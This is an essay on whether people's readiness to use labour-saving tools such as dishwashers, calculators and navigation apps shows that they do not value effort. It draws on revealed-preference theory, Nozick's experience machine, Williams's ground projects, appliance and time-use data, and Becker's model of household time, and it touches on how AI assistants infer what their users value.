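# What Choosing Convenience Shows About Whether People Value Effort

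## What is the argument from dishwashers, calculators and navigation apps?

Labour-saving tools, such as dishwashers, pocket calculators, navigation apps and, more recently, chatbots that draft letters, do all or part of a task that their users would otherwise do. People adopt these tools readily, and many of the same people say that doing things themselves matters to them. Skeptics think the behaviour conflicts with what people say, and they trust the behaviour. They argue that people who valued the effort would not hand it to a machine so readily. Others reply that someone who stops scrubbing pans has given up nothing she cared about. The dispute matters in practice because developers now build AI systems that act on guesses about what their users want. A developer who sided with the skeptics would build an assistant that offers to do nearly everything.

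Ruth is an invented but ordinary example. She runs her dishwasher every night and uses a navigation app even when driving routes she half knows. She is also writing a novel by hand, although a chatbot could give her a complete draft in a few hours. When asked, she says she values doing things herself.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose when other options were available. Ruth could wash up by hand, so her use of the dishwasher reveals a preference for the machine. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed basing the theory of consumer choice on consistency. Roughly, someone who picks A while B is available should pick B only when A is unavailable. A stated preference is one that a person reports in a survey, an interview or an instruction, as Ruth does when she tells a friend that she would never let a chatbot write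 her book.

Process value is the worth of doing an activity, apart from its result. Ruth's mornings at the notebook have process value if she would still want them knowing that she could get an equally good manuscript without writing it. Value learning is the set of methods an AI system uses to infer what people value from their choices, statements or ratings. A writing assistant that offered Ruth fewer ready-made paragraphs after she had deleted several would be doing a simple form of value learning.

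### The argument in four steps

The skeptic's case runs as follows.

1. Many people say that they value doing things themselves.
2. When a cheap tool can do the task, most people use the tool.
3. What people choose is better evidence of their values than what they say.
4. So people care about results and care little about doing.

Writers tend to make parts of this argument rather than all of it. In *Why Laziness Is a Good Thing*, Nadia Asparouhova recalls a mathematics teacher who banned calculators and parents who let drivers use GPS only when they were truly lost. The teacher and the parents thought the devices made people lazy. Asparouhova writes, "Nobody thinks using a GPS or a calculator is a sign of laziness anymore." She thinks people should get equally comfortable with services that compare restaurants or stand in line at the post office for them.

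The skeptic can use Asparouhova's history to make a stronger argument than a charge of inconsistency. If people professed to value mental arithmetic less once calculators were everywhere, perhaps they never valued it very deeply. But Asparouhova does not go on to step 4. She expects the effort to move elsewhere, with people who spend less time on menial tasks spending more on "higher cognitive goals", as programmers who can reuse old code have more time to think about what they are building.

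Spiffy's *The Convenience Premium*, a post by the head of a car-service company, is blunter. The company is built on the bet that "people will pay a premium to not do something themselves", and after twelve years and more than four million services its author has never seen that bet lose. The post compares the do-it-yourself and paid versions of nine ordinary purchases, and the paid version cost more in every case. The author has an obvious interest in the claim, and the company's experience is a skewed sample because people who prefer to do the job themselves never become customers.

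The clearest popular statement of step 3 comes from the advertising trade press. MediaPost's *Navigating the AI Say-Do Gap* argues that what people say about AI reflects their aspirational self, while "their behavior is a surrender to utility". It cites as evidence that half of US consumers say they would rather buy from brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising, while nearly 53% of Americans use AI regularly. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two groups could overlap by as little as about 3% of the population, and a person in both can dislike AI-generated advertising and still ask a chatbot for a recipe.

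*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives better support for step 3. It compares what people said drove their wish for help with what predicted it in their behaviour. People ranked urgency first, but urgency predicted almost nothing, while the effort of composing the text predicted a good deal (a correlation of 0.597). A model that used people's stated priorities was right 57.7% of the time, worse than naive baselines, and one that used their behaviour was right between 61% and 62% of the time. So people can be wrong about their own motives. But using behaviour instead of stated priorities improved accuracy by only about four percentage points, and someone who wants help with a piece of writing may still value writing.

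The OECD, which relies on stated preferences in its own household survey, grants that data on real choices are reliable and valid because they reflect the constraints people face. It adds that analysts can learn from such data only about options that exist.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a related view of paid work as a whole. They point out that families stopped sending their children to work once mechanisation had made them rich enough to do without the wages, and they suggest that future law may come to treat adult labour as superfluous or even inhumane. They are recruiting for a company that wants to bring about full automation. The precedent does show that people did a great deal of past work from need, so that work is poor evidence that anyone valued it. But the activities they expect people to choose once free include educating themselves and solving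 puzzles, and solving puzzles takes effort that nobody needs to make.

Much of this relies on counting effort as a cost. In *How much extra for “not lazy”?* (2026), on Seth's Blog, Seth Godin calls laziness "an economic consideration". His example is an operating theatre, which stays clean because people work hard to keep it so, and that work is expensive. This seems right for an operating theatre, but it is much less obvious for Ruth's novel, where the effort may be part of what she wants.

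### What the argument is aimed at

The skeptic disputes the claim that people want to do things, not just have results and enjoy experiences. The best-known defence of that claim is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to pick the next two, and while inside does not know that none of it is happening. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, and offers three reasons. They want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them; they want to be a certain sort of person, which nobody floating in a tank can be; and they want contact with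 a reality deeper than anything people can construct. The first reason is the relevant one here, and Nozick thinks people often want an experience, such as that of writing a novel, because they want to do the thing itself.

A dishwasher is closer to Nozick's "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced, than to his experience machine, because it really does clean the plates. What disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". The skeptic can fairly reply that people have been buying small result machines for generations without seeming much disturbed.

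The skeptic can also question the evidence on Nozick's side. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Weijers were averse to plugging in. But nobody has ever been offered a real experience machine, so these answers to a hypothetical question are stated preferences, which, under step 3, we should discount.

When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. If he is right, everyone plugging in would show that people had stopped caring about something valuable, not that it had no value. The argument from dishwashers can show at most what people value, so it does not refute his claim.

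### Chores and core projects

The main reply is that people do drop chores, but that this tells us little about anything else. Downes and Mines (2026), in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, observe that people seek out tricky puzzles and endurance sports for the effort, and are probably happy to skip the effort of doing the dishes. Painting develops a person in a way that washing up does little to, and someone who wants to be a painter gains nothing when a program makes the picture.

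Downes and Mines give two further reasons for choosing effort: it shows other people that one cares, as when someone nurses a spouse through a long illness, and society treats hard work as morally good. Neither is quite process value. A letter of condolence from a chatbot disappoints because of what the recipient concludes about the sender, and a sender who hid the chatbot might get the same thanks. Even self-development is a kind of result, though nobody else can deliver it. A teacher's essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) similarly mixes process value with the value of results. If the teacher left students' handwriting and stylistic quirks to an AI, the teacher would lose knowledge of the students, which is a by-product of the work. But the essay also treats brainstorming an essay or outlining a painting as more than a "mere" precursor to an output, which is a claim about process value.

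The usual way to distinguish the painting from the dishes draws on the British philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project. As Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Williams began with what he called categorical desires, the ones a person could offer as reasons for going on living at all. Ruth wants clean plates because she expects to eat tomorrow, whereas her wish to finish the novel is part of why she wants tomorrow to come. A ground project is an undertaking that arises from categorical desires, is bound up with the person's existence, and gives her life much of its meaning. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, notes that for Williams a ground project may be altruistic, may demand self-sacrifice, or may be something like an involvement with one other person.

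Williams used the idea against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his objection that it is absurd to ask someone to step aside from "what his life is about" whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. Part of his complaint was that a theory based only on consequences makes no distinction between an outcome that consists in what I do and one that merely follows from it. In step 4, the skeptic attributes much the same indifference to ordinary people.

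A "core project" is an activity or commitment that gives a person's life much of its point. The term derives from Williams's idea but is a little less demanding, because raising a child or writing a novel qualifies without any thought of life and death. Personality psychologists also use the term, and *The Sustainable Pursuit of Core Projects* (2017) proposes that human flourishing depends on being able to keep such projects going.

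This distinction shows the gap in the skeptic's argument. Step 2 is based on chores and errands, but step 4 is about doing things in general. The argument therefore works only if the tasks people hand over are a fair sample of the tasks they say they value doing. Washing dishes, which Ruth leaves to a machine, is not part of anything she would call her life's work. Experiments on identity and automation provide evidence on whether people in general treat their central activities differently.

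But the reply has its own weakness, because a defender can relabel any task as a chore once people have given it up, and then no behaviour could ever count against the value of effort. The reply is only worth much if the defender says in advance which activities are core for a given person. Ruth can do that for herself, but not everyone can, and the line between core activities and chores moves. Ward-Jackson (2024) was appalled at the prospect of a rented house without a dishwasher, then discovered that she did not mind the time with her hands in warm water, "neither tapping nor scrolling".

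Chores can also matter collectively even when no single chore does. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Betsey Stevenson is unsympathetic to nostalgia for tedious work and says that women mostly embraced household appliances. She also describes a "meaning gap" that followed, as housework became less necessary and many women found that constant activity no longer served a compelling purpose. Betty Friedan, who wrote about the problem in 1963, wanted women to build their identities around education, civic life, creative pursuits and, for many, paid work. She did not blame the appliances. This history suggests that people can be right to give up chores and still need something to replace them.

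Philosophers also disagree about whether most of life's meaning comes from projects. Kieran Setiya has argued that a meaningful life consists in activities that are complete at every moment, such as a walk with no destination. Kauppinen replies in *Against Seizing the Day* (2021) that such activities are not enough and that meaning requires success in valuable projects. Scripter's view in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* is closer to Setiya's, and he denies that ground projects are the only source of meaning. If Setiya or Scripter is right, a driver who enjoyed finding her way might lose something meaningful by using a navigation app, even if finding her way was never one of her ground projects.

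### Three questions

People on both sides tend to confuse three questions. One is which tasks people hand over, which they keep, and what they do with the time they save. Researchers can answer much of that with surveys, sales figures and time diaries.

What people's behaviour shows about their values is a separate question. Ruth may use the navigation app because she dislikes navigating, because she is late, or because she would rather think about chapter nine, and the record of her trips looks the same in each case.

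The last question is what a machine should infer, and the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. An unwanted route suggestion only makes Ruth glance at a screen. But an assistant with data on her driving and her kitchen, and none on her notebooks, might reasonably make the more serious mistake of predicting that she would like someone to finish the book for her.

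## How widely have people given up these tasks, and what did they do with the time?

The skeptic's argument depends on the premise that most people use a cheap tool when it can do a task. That is true of dishwashers in the United States, though by a smaller majority than one might expect. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, asks households which appliances they have and how often they run them. Its *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026) reports that 99.5 million of 132.5 million homes have a dishwasher, but 19.2 million of those homes, or 19%, run it zero times a week. Including homes without a dishwasher, about 39% of American households don't use one in a typical week. Ruth runs hers every night, but only about one home in ten runs a dishwasher seven or more times a week.

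Of the 113.0 million homes with a clothes washer, only 1.5 million (1.3%) leave it unused, so household machines do not generally sit idle. Dishwashers probably go unused more often because they save less work. A week's laundry can take half a day by hand, while a few plates take a few minutes. The Day's *Dishwashers often go unused, survey finds* describes an earlier EIA survey in which about one in five dishwashers (15.9 million of 80.1 million) also went unused in a typical week, so people are not still getting used to the machine.

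Most of those 19 million households probably leave the dishwasher unused for reasons other than a preference for washing up by hand. About 74% of American homes cook a hot meal at least once a day, so people are still making dirty dishes. Household size explains little. Using EIA's 2020 survey, Jagger (2024), in *Dishwashers, Clothes Washers, and Behavioral Impacts*, found that homes that don't use their dishwasher average 2.3 people, the same as homes that run it two or three times a week.

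Renting matters more. In 2024, 31% of renters with a dishwasher never ran it in a typical week, against 15% of owner-occupiers. Within each group, the type of building makes almost no difference. About 15% of owners and 30% of renters leave the machine idle, whether they live in houses or apartments. Tenants often have a dishwasher because a landlord installed it, and Jagger suggests that they may be reluctant to ask for a repair if it breaks. Jagger also mentions distrust of the technology, wanting to get the job done at once, and the habits of immigrants who grew up without dishwashers and use them as drying racks. In one study Jagger cites, only 43% of dishwasher owners thought the machine cleaned better than they could.

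Much of Jagger's list is conjecture, but it includes personal preference. Some of the 19 million may be like Ward-Jackson, who turned out not to mind washing up. However, the usage counts don't distinguish people like her from those who had no choice, such as a tenant with a broken pump.

Cooking is perhaps better evidence that people value effort. In about half of American homes, people cook two or more hot meals a day, although they could eat out or buy ready meals. But their motive is unclear, because eating out costs more and a hot meal may take very little work. About 44% of homes use an air fryer at least once a week.

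### Who decides to buy the machine

Dishwashers also spread slowly. About 7% of American homes had one in 1960 and 73% in 2020, according to Works in Progress' *Inventing the dishwasher*. Other products spread much faster. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a statistical study of 31 consumer durables, estimates that a product reaching 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual ceiling, while one reaching 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years.

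Appliances that entertain people spread faster than appliances that save them work. Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) found this pattern in both the United States and Britain from the 1920s onwards. It is still visible in the United States, where only 5.4 million homes, about 4%, use no television, according to EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), while 39% do not use a dishwasher. If people mainly wanted to escape effort, we would expect them to have bought the washing machine before the television.

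Bowden and Offer attribute the difference partly to rapid technical progress in entertainment, which kept getting cheaper. They also point out that housework appliances, unlike entertainment appliances, are gendered. A washing machine mainly helps the person who does the washing, while everyone in the house can watch the television. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, add that a male breadwinner might put his own entertainment ahead of reducing his wife's housework.

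They cover postwar Britain, where influences other than taste are unusually easy to see. They give the following ownership rates for 1959, as percentages.

| Country | Refrigerators | Washing machines | Vacuum cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 93 | 73 |
| Switzerland | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Australia | 75 | 39 | 71 |
| England and Wales | 14.6 | 29.3 | 70.5 |
| France | 18 | 19 | 22 |

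These numbers probably don't show that the British minded laundry far less than Americans did. British households bought the vacuum cleaner, the cheapest of the three machines, about as often as American households did.

In 1959 a washing machine cost between £120 and £174 in Britain, which was nine to thirteen weeks' pay for the average man in full-time manual work. Part of the price was tax. From 1951 to 1958 the government charged purchase tax on most household durables at between 50% and about two-thirds of the wholesale price, to hold down spending and protect the pound. Credit rules often required buyers to pay half the price upfront.

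Some households stopped doing their own washing without buying a washing machine. In 1963, 39% of households in the highest income quartile used a laundry or launderette, compared with 22% in the lowest. Ownership figures therefore understate how many people had given up the chore.

Scott and Pavlisa then ask whether a wife's earnings affected what the household bought. Using a 1953 national survey, they estimated how appliance ownership varied with each spouse's pay, controlling for factors such as age, housing and number of children. An extra £10 earned by the wife was associated with a rise of 0.19 percentage points in the chance of owning a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for an extra £10 earned by the husband. Both effects are small, but the wife's is about twice the husband's. In data for 1969 to 1981, households with a working wife were 4.6 points more likely to own a washing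 machine. Among those households, each extra £1 in the wife's hourly pay went with a further rise of 2.8 to 4.4 points.

Opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the wife's time, fits the hourly pay result better than bargaining power does. A woman who could earn a good wage gives up more money for each hour she spends at the washtub. The evidence is poor for the bargaining explanation, in which a wife who brings in more money gets more say over how the couple spends it, because the ratio of her earnings to her husband's had no detectable effect in either period. These are correlations, however, and couples who wanted a machine may also have been couples in which the wife wanted a job.

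Whether a household buys a machine may not show what the person who does the work prefers. A woman who hated washday might have kept scrubbing sheets because her husband preferred a television or because the Treasury had made the machine too expensive. A landlord or spouse can also install a dishwasher for someone who was content to wash dishes by hand. The skeptic is therefore using figures on what households own to draw a conclusion about what individuals care about.

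### Calculators and navigation apps

The pocket calculator fits the skeptic's premise much better. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, a $395 pocket calculator that could do the logarithms and trigonometry engineers had done on slide rules. By 1976 Texas Instruments was selling a scientific calculator for about $25, and Keuffel & Esser, a leading American maker of slide rules, was leaving the business. Within about four years, engineers had dropped a tool that their profession had used for generations.

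Resistance to calculators came mainly from schools. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association in the field, recommended calculators for pupils of all ages, and in 1986 a group of teachers picketed its annual meeting in protest. The SAT, the American college entrance test, did not allow calculators until 1994. It makes sense that teachers held out longer than engineers, since a machine that gives engineers the answers they need may keep pupils from learning to find answers themselves.

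This still does little to help a defender of process value, because the teachers wanted a result of doing sums, the skill, and wanted it for children rather than for themselves. The skeptic has a good case that few adults ever cared about long division for its own sake, but the calculator didn't displace anything that many adults had claimed to love.

Navigation apps are very widely used. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of American smartphone owners used their phones at least occasionally for turn-by-turn directions while driving, and just under a third did so frequently. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2024 that Google Maps had more than two billion monthly users, though that total includes people who use it only for other purposes, such as checking when a shop closes.

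Totals like these also mix trips on unfamiliar roads with trips on familiar ones. On an unfamiliar road, a driver without the app would have to use a paper map or risk getting lost, so using the app shows little about whether she enjoys finding the way. Familiar roads would be a better test, because she could manage without it. But even there she may turn it on to check for traffic jams, which gives her information she couldn't get through her own effort, as well as saving her work.

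### Did household machines save time?

We need to know whether people saved any time before we can ask what they did with it. Calculators and navigation apps save seconds or minutes at a time, scattered through the day. For household appliances, there are time diaries going back a century, and scholars have argued about them for fifty years.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan questioned whether household technology reduced the time women spent on housework. *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) cites a 1928 study in Oregon in which farm wives spent 61 hours a week on housework and wives in town, who were more likely to have electricity, spent 63.4. Just after the Second World War, economists at Bryn Mawr College found a wider gap in the same direction, with about 61 hours on farms and 81 in large cities. Cowan also cites the sociologist JoAnn Vanek, who surveyed studies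 from 1920 to 1970 and found that the housework of women without paid jobs had stayed remarkably constant, at an average of 53 hours a week. The studies define housework differently, as Cowan warns, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.

Housework hours stayed high even though the machines worked, which Cowan attributes partly to the loss of household help. The number of paid domestic servants in the United States fell from 98.9 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920, and unmarried daughters and aunts who had helped at home found jobs elsewhere. In many middle-class homes, the housewife who bought a washing machine took on laundry that a laundress would otherwise have done.

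Standards probably rose as well. Families changed their sheets and underwear more often, and mothers now had to sterilise bottles, plan balanced meals and drive children to music lessons. Cowan acknowledges that she cannot prove people expected cleaner homes. If they did, that is hard for the skeptic to explain, because people who only wanted less effort could have kept the old standards and rested. But it doesn't show that women valued the extra laundry, because the women's magazines of the 1920s presented washing as an expression of love and made readers feel guilty about dirty clothes. Cowan allows that some of this guilt may have come from new advertising techniques rather than from any change in what readers felt.

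The opposing case comes mainly from economists. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) modelled households' decisions whether to adopt the new appliances, and argued that these helped to free women from the home. *The household equipment revolution*, an essay by Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner for a book about the appliance maker Miele, reports that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on housework in 1900 and only 18 in 1975. It also describes a study of twelve farm wives in 1945–46. For one of them, a Mrs Verett of Texas, the time to wash a 38-pound load fell from about four hours by hand to 41 minutes with electrical equipment, and the ironing fell from four and a half hours to one and three-quarters.

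Mrs Verett's laundry is good evidence that a machine saves time on each load, but it doesn't show how many loads she went on to do, which is what Cowan's argument is about. The larger disagreement, over whether hours fell from 58 to 18 or didn't fall at all, has at least two sources.

The result depends partly on whose time researchers measure. Vanek's constant figure is for women without paid jobs. Women with jobs spent about 26 hours on housework, compared with 55 for other married women, according to Vanek's figures as quoted by Scott and Pavlisa. As more wives took jobs, the average could fall substantially even if neither group changed its habits.

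The trend also depends on what counts as housework. The steepest declines are in cooking, cleaning and laundry. Daminger points out in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that household labour per person rose by about two hours a week over the twentieth century if it includes shopping, managing the family's money and looking after children and elderly relatives.

Daminger takes that figure from the economist Valerie Ramey, who combined nearly every American time-use study since 1912. *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010) found that household work by women of prime working age fell by six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, then by another twelve by 2005. Most of the later fall came between 1965 and 1975. Ramey finds this surprising, because appliances had mostly spread before 1965. Dishwashers spread later, with only 14% of families owning one by 1965,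 but they can't explain much of the pattern, because household work by prime-age adults stopped falling in the mid-1970s while dishwashers went on spreading.

All of these comparisons use the passing of years as a stand-in for owning appliances. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) instead used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they had at home. It found that owning domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid work and sometimes went with more of it.

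In reply, Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, accused them of confusing differences between households with changes over time. A family of six may buy a dishwasher because it has so many dishes, and may still spend longer in the kitchen than a couple who wash up by hand. Gershuny seems right. Jagger's American figures show a similar difference, with an average of 3.3 people in homes that run the dishwasher daily and 1.9 in homes that run it once a week. Measuring how a dishwasher changes the time a family spends on housework would require following the same family before and after it got one.

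On balance, household machines cut the time each task took, but for decades many women spent much of the time saved on more tasks or on work that servants used to do. The large fall in women's total housework hours came later, as they moved into paid work.

### Where the hours went

In Ramey's figures, most of the time women saved on household work went to paid work, rather than to the higher things Asparouhova expects people to turn to when they shed menial tasks. Women aged 25 to 54 did about 18 hours less household work a week in 2005 than in 1900, and about 18 hours more paid work. Men did less paid work and more household work. Weekly leisure for this age group as a whole was about the same in 2005 as in 1900. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that women gained between four and eight hours of leisure a week, but they start counting in 1965, when the big fall in housework began.

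Appliances may have led women to take jobs, but the link is less certain than the exchange of hours suggests. *Number of working women increased due to appliance ownership* (2011) describes research by the economist Steven Lugauer on the 1960s, when the share of American married women in work rose from 33% to 43% and ownership of household appliances also rose sharply. Lugauer attributes much of the rise in employment, though not all of it, to the appliances. Scott and Pavlisa note that in Britain the contraceptive pill, legal abortion and equal pay laws changed women's prospects over much the same period as the washing machine. Whatever the cause, a woman who swapped the washtub for a job was still putting in effort, now for pay, and we can't tell from the hours alone whether she found the job worth doing apart from the wage.

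Some of the freed time also went to childcare. American parents have spent less time on cooking and laundry and more on childcare, with childcare time rising most among the college-educated. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, March 2009* (2009) shows a similar shift among women. Between 1992 and 2006, their weekly time on domestic activities such as cooking, laundry and cleaning fell by an hour and ten minutes, and their time on childcare rose by the same amount. Their total household work, including shopping, hardly changed from about 33 and a half hours a week.

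People may have dropped chores partly to make room for a core project, as a defender of effort could argue. Ramey and a co-author offer a less flattering theory, that American parents spend more time on childcare because they are competing to get their children into good colleges. They tested it against Canada, where universities are not ranked as steeply, and found that college-educated parents there had not increased their childcare time over the previous twenty years. If the theory is right, some of the extra hours in America went on tutoring and building up a child's after-school record, and many of those parents might happily have paid someone else to do it.

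Television is the skeptic's best example. Bowden and Offer found that housework appliances did not shorten domestic working hours until television arrived and took up a large part of the day. It still does. In about 72% of American homes, the main set is on for at least four hours on a weekend day, though not necessarily with anyone watching. People did exchange effort for something very easy. But Bowden and Offer add that viewing seems to have grown only until it no longer gave more satisfaction than housework. If so, the last half-hour of housework was about as satisfying as the last half-hour of television, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people do chores only because they can't avoid them.

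## What does choosing a labour-saving tool reveal?

If the last half-hour of housework can be about as satisfying as the last half-hour of television, someone who leaves the dishes to a machine may only slightly prefer what she does instead. We can learn from her choice how washing up compares with that alternative, but only if we know what the alternative was. Economists have a standard way of making this comparison, although the original version did not include process value.

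### Time as a cost and as a benefit

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, the economist Gary Becker (1965) argued that a household is like a "small factory", in which people combine the goods they buy with their own time to make the things they want. Seeing a play takes actors, a theatre and an evening, so its full cost is the ticket price plus what the evening would have been worth in another use. Getting plates clean takes either soap, hot water and half an hour, or a dishwasher, detergent and a few minutes.

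On this account, people may adopt a labour-saving tool simply because their time has become more valuable or the tool has become cheaper. Becker's example of shaving is awkward for the skeptic, because men saved time by doing for themselves a job they had been paying barbers to do. In the 1920s, shaves were an important part of American barbers' sales. By the 1950s they were a negligible part, because men were shaving at home with safety razors and electric razors, which saved them the trip and the wait.

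But Becker's model can't show whether people value effort, because it assumes that they don't. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) explain in *National Time Accounting* that, in the model, cooking affects a person only through the later enjoyment of eating. Heckman (2014) notes in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker* that the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter stressed this as a key limitation. Someone who used the model to interpret dishwasher sales would conclude that people care only about getting clean plates, but that conclusion would come from the model's assumption rather than from the sales.

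In 1975, Pollak and Wachter dropped the assumption that people care only about what housework produces, not about the time they spend doing it. *Notes on Time Use* (Pollak, 1999) illustrates the change with a person who wants a home-cooked meal and a clean house. If she hires someone to do the work, only the meal and the clean house matter to her. If she does it herself, how she splits her time between cooking and cleaning matters too, unless she is indifferent between them. Two people with the same kitchen, appetite and wish for a clean house will divide their time differently if one of them enjoys cooking more.

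Thomas Juster, an economist who studied how people use their time, used the term "process benefits" for the value of doing an activity, apart from its result. Juster and two co-authors gave the example of painting one's house, where how much someone likes painting matters separately from how satisfied she is with the fresh paint. Process benefits can be negative, as when the person painting hates ladders. They can also be the main reason for an activity. A National Academies report on time use notes that the activity of fishing is often worth far more than the fish caught.

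In 1985 Juster tried to measure process benefits by asking people to rate activities from 0 to 10. He told them to rate how much they liked doing each activity, not how important they thought it was. Krueger and colleagues doubt that the answers are reliable, because people may answer by working out how much they ought to enjoy an activity, and a parent may not want to tell an interviewer that childcare is dull.

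Juster's question is also too narrow for the dispute about effort. Ruth may spend a miserable morning stuck on chapter nine and still want to be the one who writes it. A rating of how much she liked the morning would not capture this. Process value has to include everything she values about doing the task, whether or not she enjoys it, minus whatever she finds unpleasant.

### When is it worth using the tool?

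Suppose a dishwasher gets Ruth's plates exactly as clean as she would. Let v be the value to her of an hour of washing up, after subtracting its unpleasantness and ignoring the clean plates. Let w be the value of her best alternative use of an hour, h the number of hours the machine saves, and p its cost per use.

If she washes up by hand, she gets v for each of the h hours, or hv in all. If she uses the machine, she gets hw from the time she saves and pays p. She has clean plates either way, so they make no difference to the comparison. She does better with the machine when hw − p is greater than hv. Dividing by h gives the condition for adoption:

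v < w − p/h

Suppose a dishwasher saves Ruth half an hour and costs 75 cents a load, or $1.50 for each hour saved. If an hour of her evening is worth $12 to her in its best other use, she uses the machine when an hour of washing up is worth less than $10.50 to her. An observer who sees her switch it on learns only that this value is below $10.50. It could be $10, which would make washing up nearly as good as whatever she does instead. It could also be zero, or negative if she loathes the job.

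If she spends the saved time on her novel, and an hour of writing is worth $30 to her, the threshold rises to $28.50. She will then use the machine even if an hour of washing up is worth $20 to her, because half an hour of washing up is worth $10 to her and half an hour of writing, less the cost of the load, is worth $14.25. She values washing up a good deal, but she gives it up for something that takes more effort.

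A person's wage can be a very poor estimate of w. Becker pointed out that people often forgo less pay by using time in the evenings and at weekends, because many firms are closed then. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) adds that the wage leaves out what people get from the work itself. An hour of work is worth more than the pay to someone who finds the job meaningful or learns from it, and less to someone who finds it draining.

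The tool may also do the task better than its user would. If cleaner plates are worth an extra $1 a load to Ruth, the threshold in the $12 case rises by $2 an hour, to $12.50. She might then use the machine even if she liked washing up slightly more than anything else she could be doing. Similarly, a driver who loves finding her own way may still want an app's traffic warnings.

Doing a task by hand also doesn't prove that someone enjoys it. If a 75-cent dishwasher load saves only three minutes of washing up, it costs $15 for each hour saved. With w at $12, the threshold falls to minus $3, so someone who mildly dislikes washing up will still do it by hand. Some of the 19 million American households that don't use their dishwashers may be in that position.

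### The tasks people hand over are a biased sample

People tend to use labour-saving tools for the tasks they value least, so those tasks are not a fair sample for judging whether people value effort in general.

Suppose someone has ten regular tasks. An hour spent on the first is worth $2 to her, an hour on the second $4, and so on up to $20 for the tenth. Each task has a tool that costs as much and saves as much time as the dishwasher, and her time is worth $12 an hour in other uses, so the threshold is again $10.50. She hands over the five tasks worth $2 to $10, which average $6 an hour, and keeps the five worth $12 to $20, which average $16. The average for all ten is $11. Anyone who looked only at her tools would underestimate that average by $5, and a defender of effort who looked only at the tasks she keeps would overestimate it by $5.

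The number of tools she uses doesn't show how much she values doing the tasks herself. Suppose her time becomes more valuable, so that w rises from $12 to $16 and the threshold rises to $14.50. She now also hands over the tasks worth $12 and $14, which takes her from five tools to seven, even though she values every task as much as before. People could therefore have grown richer and bought more appliances over a century with no change in how much they cared about doing things themselves.

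The real sample is probably more skewed than this one, because firms decide which tools to make. A machine that finished people's crosswords would not be hard to build, but few people would buy it.

The skeptic can object that the values in this example are invented and all positive. The arithmetic would work equally well if they ran from minus $10 to $8, in which case she would hand over all ten tasks and the skeptic would be right about her. But to show that real people are like this, the skeptic would need evidence that they hand over nearly everything a good tool can do, and dishwasher sales can't show that.

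### Can we read values off choices at all?

The inequality assumes that washing up has some value to Ruth, and an observer tries to work out that value from what she does. Many economists have preferred not to talk about what goes on in people's minds. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes two claims that go by the name of revealed preference theory. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices.

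If a preference is only a pattern of choices, then saying that Ruth prefers the dishwasher just means that she uses it every night. We can be very sure of that, because we have watched her do it, but it doesn't explain why she does it. Saying that she uses it because she prefers it would mean that she uses it because she uses it. The skeptic's conclusion is about why people use the tools, and this definition leaves that question open.

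The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised related objections in the 1970s. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) pointed out that people who follow a moral or social code may act as if they had preferences that they don't have. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) discussed commitment, a motive that leads people to do what they think is right even when something else would leave them better off. If economists define people's preferences as whatever they choose, everyone will look self-interested, however much they give up. Sen (1977) called this "definitional egoism" and thought it amounted to saying only that people's choices are consistent.

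A commitment can make someone seem to value effort more or less than they do. A man who irons his father's shirts by hand every Sunday because he promised to may get nothing from the ironing. A woman who loves cooking may buy ready meals because she and her flatmates have agreed to keep the kitchen free.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman is a persistent critic of revealed preference theory. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2012) examines the idea that preferences are rankings that represent choices, and *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) describes the theory as "completely untenable". One of the main objections is that people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. In an example that Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about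 what Sam will eat next. Someone may also run her dishwasher because she believes it uses less water than washing by hand. Her choice shows her concern for water, and she might go back to the sink if she learned that she was wrong.

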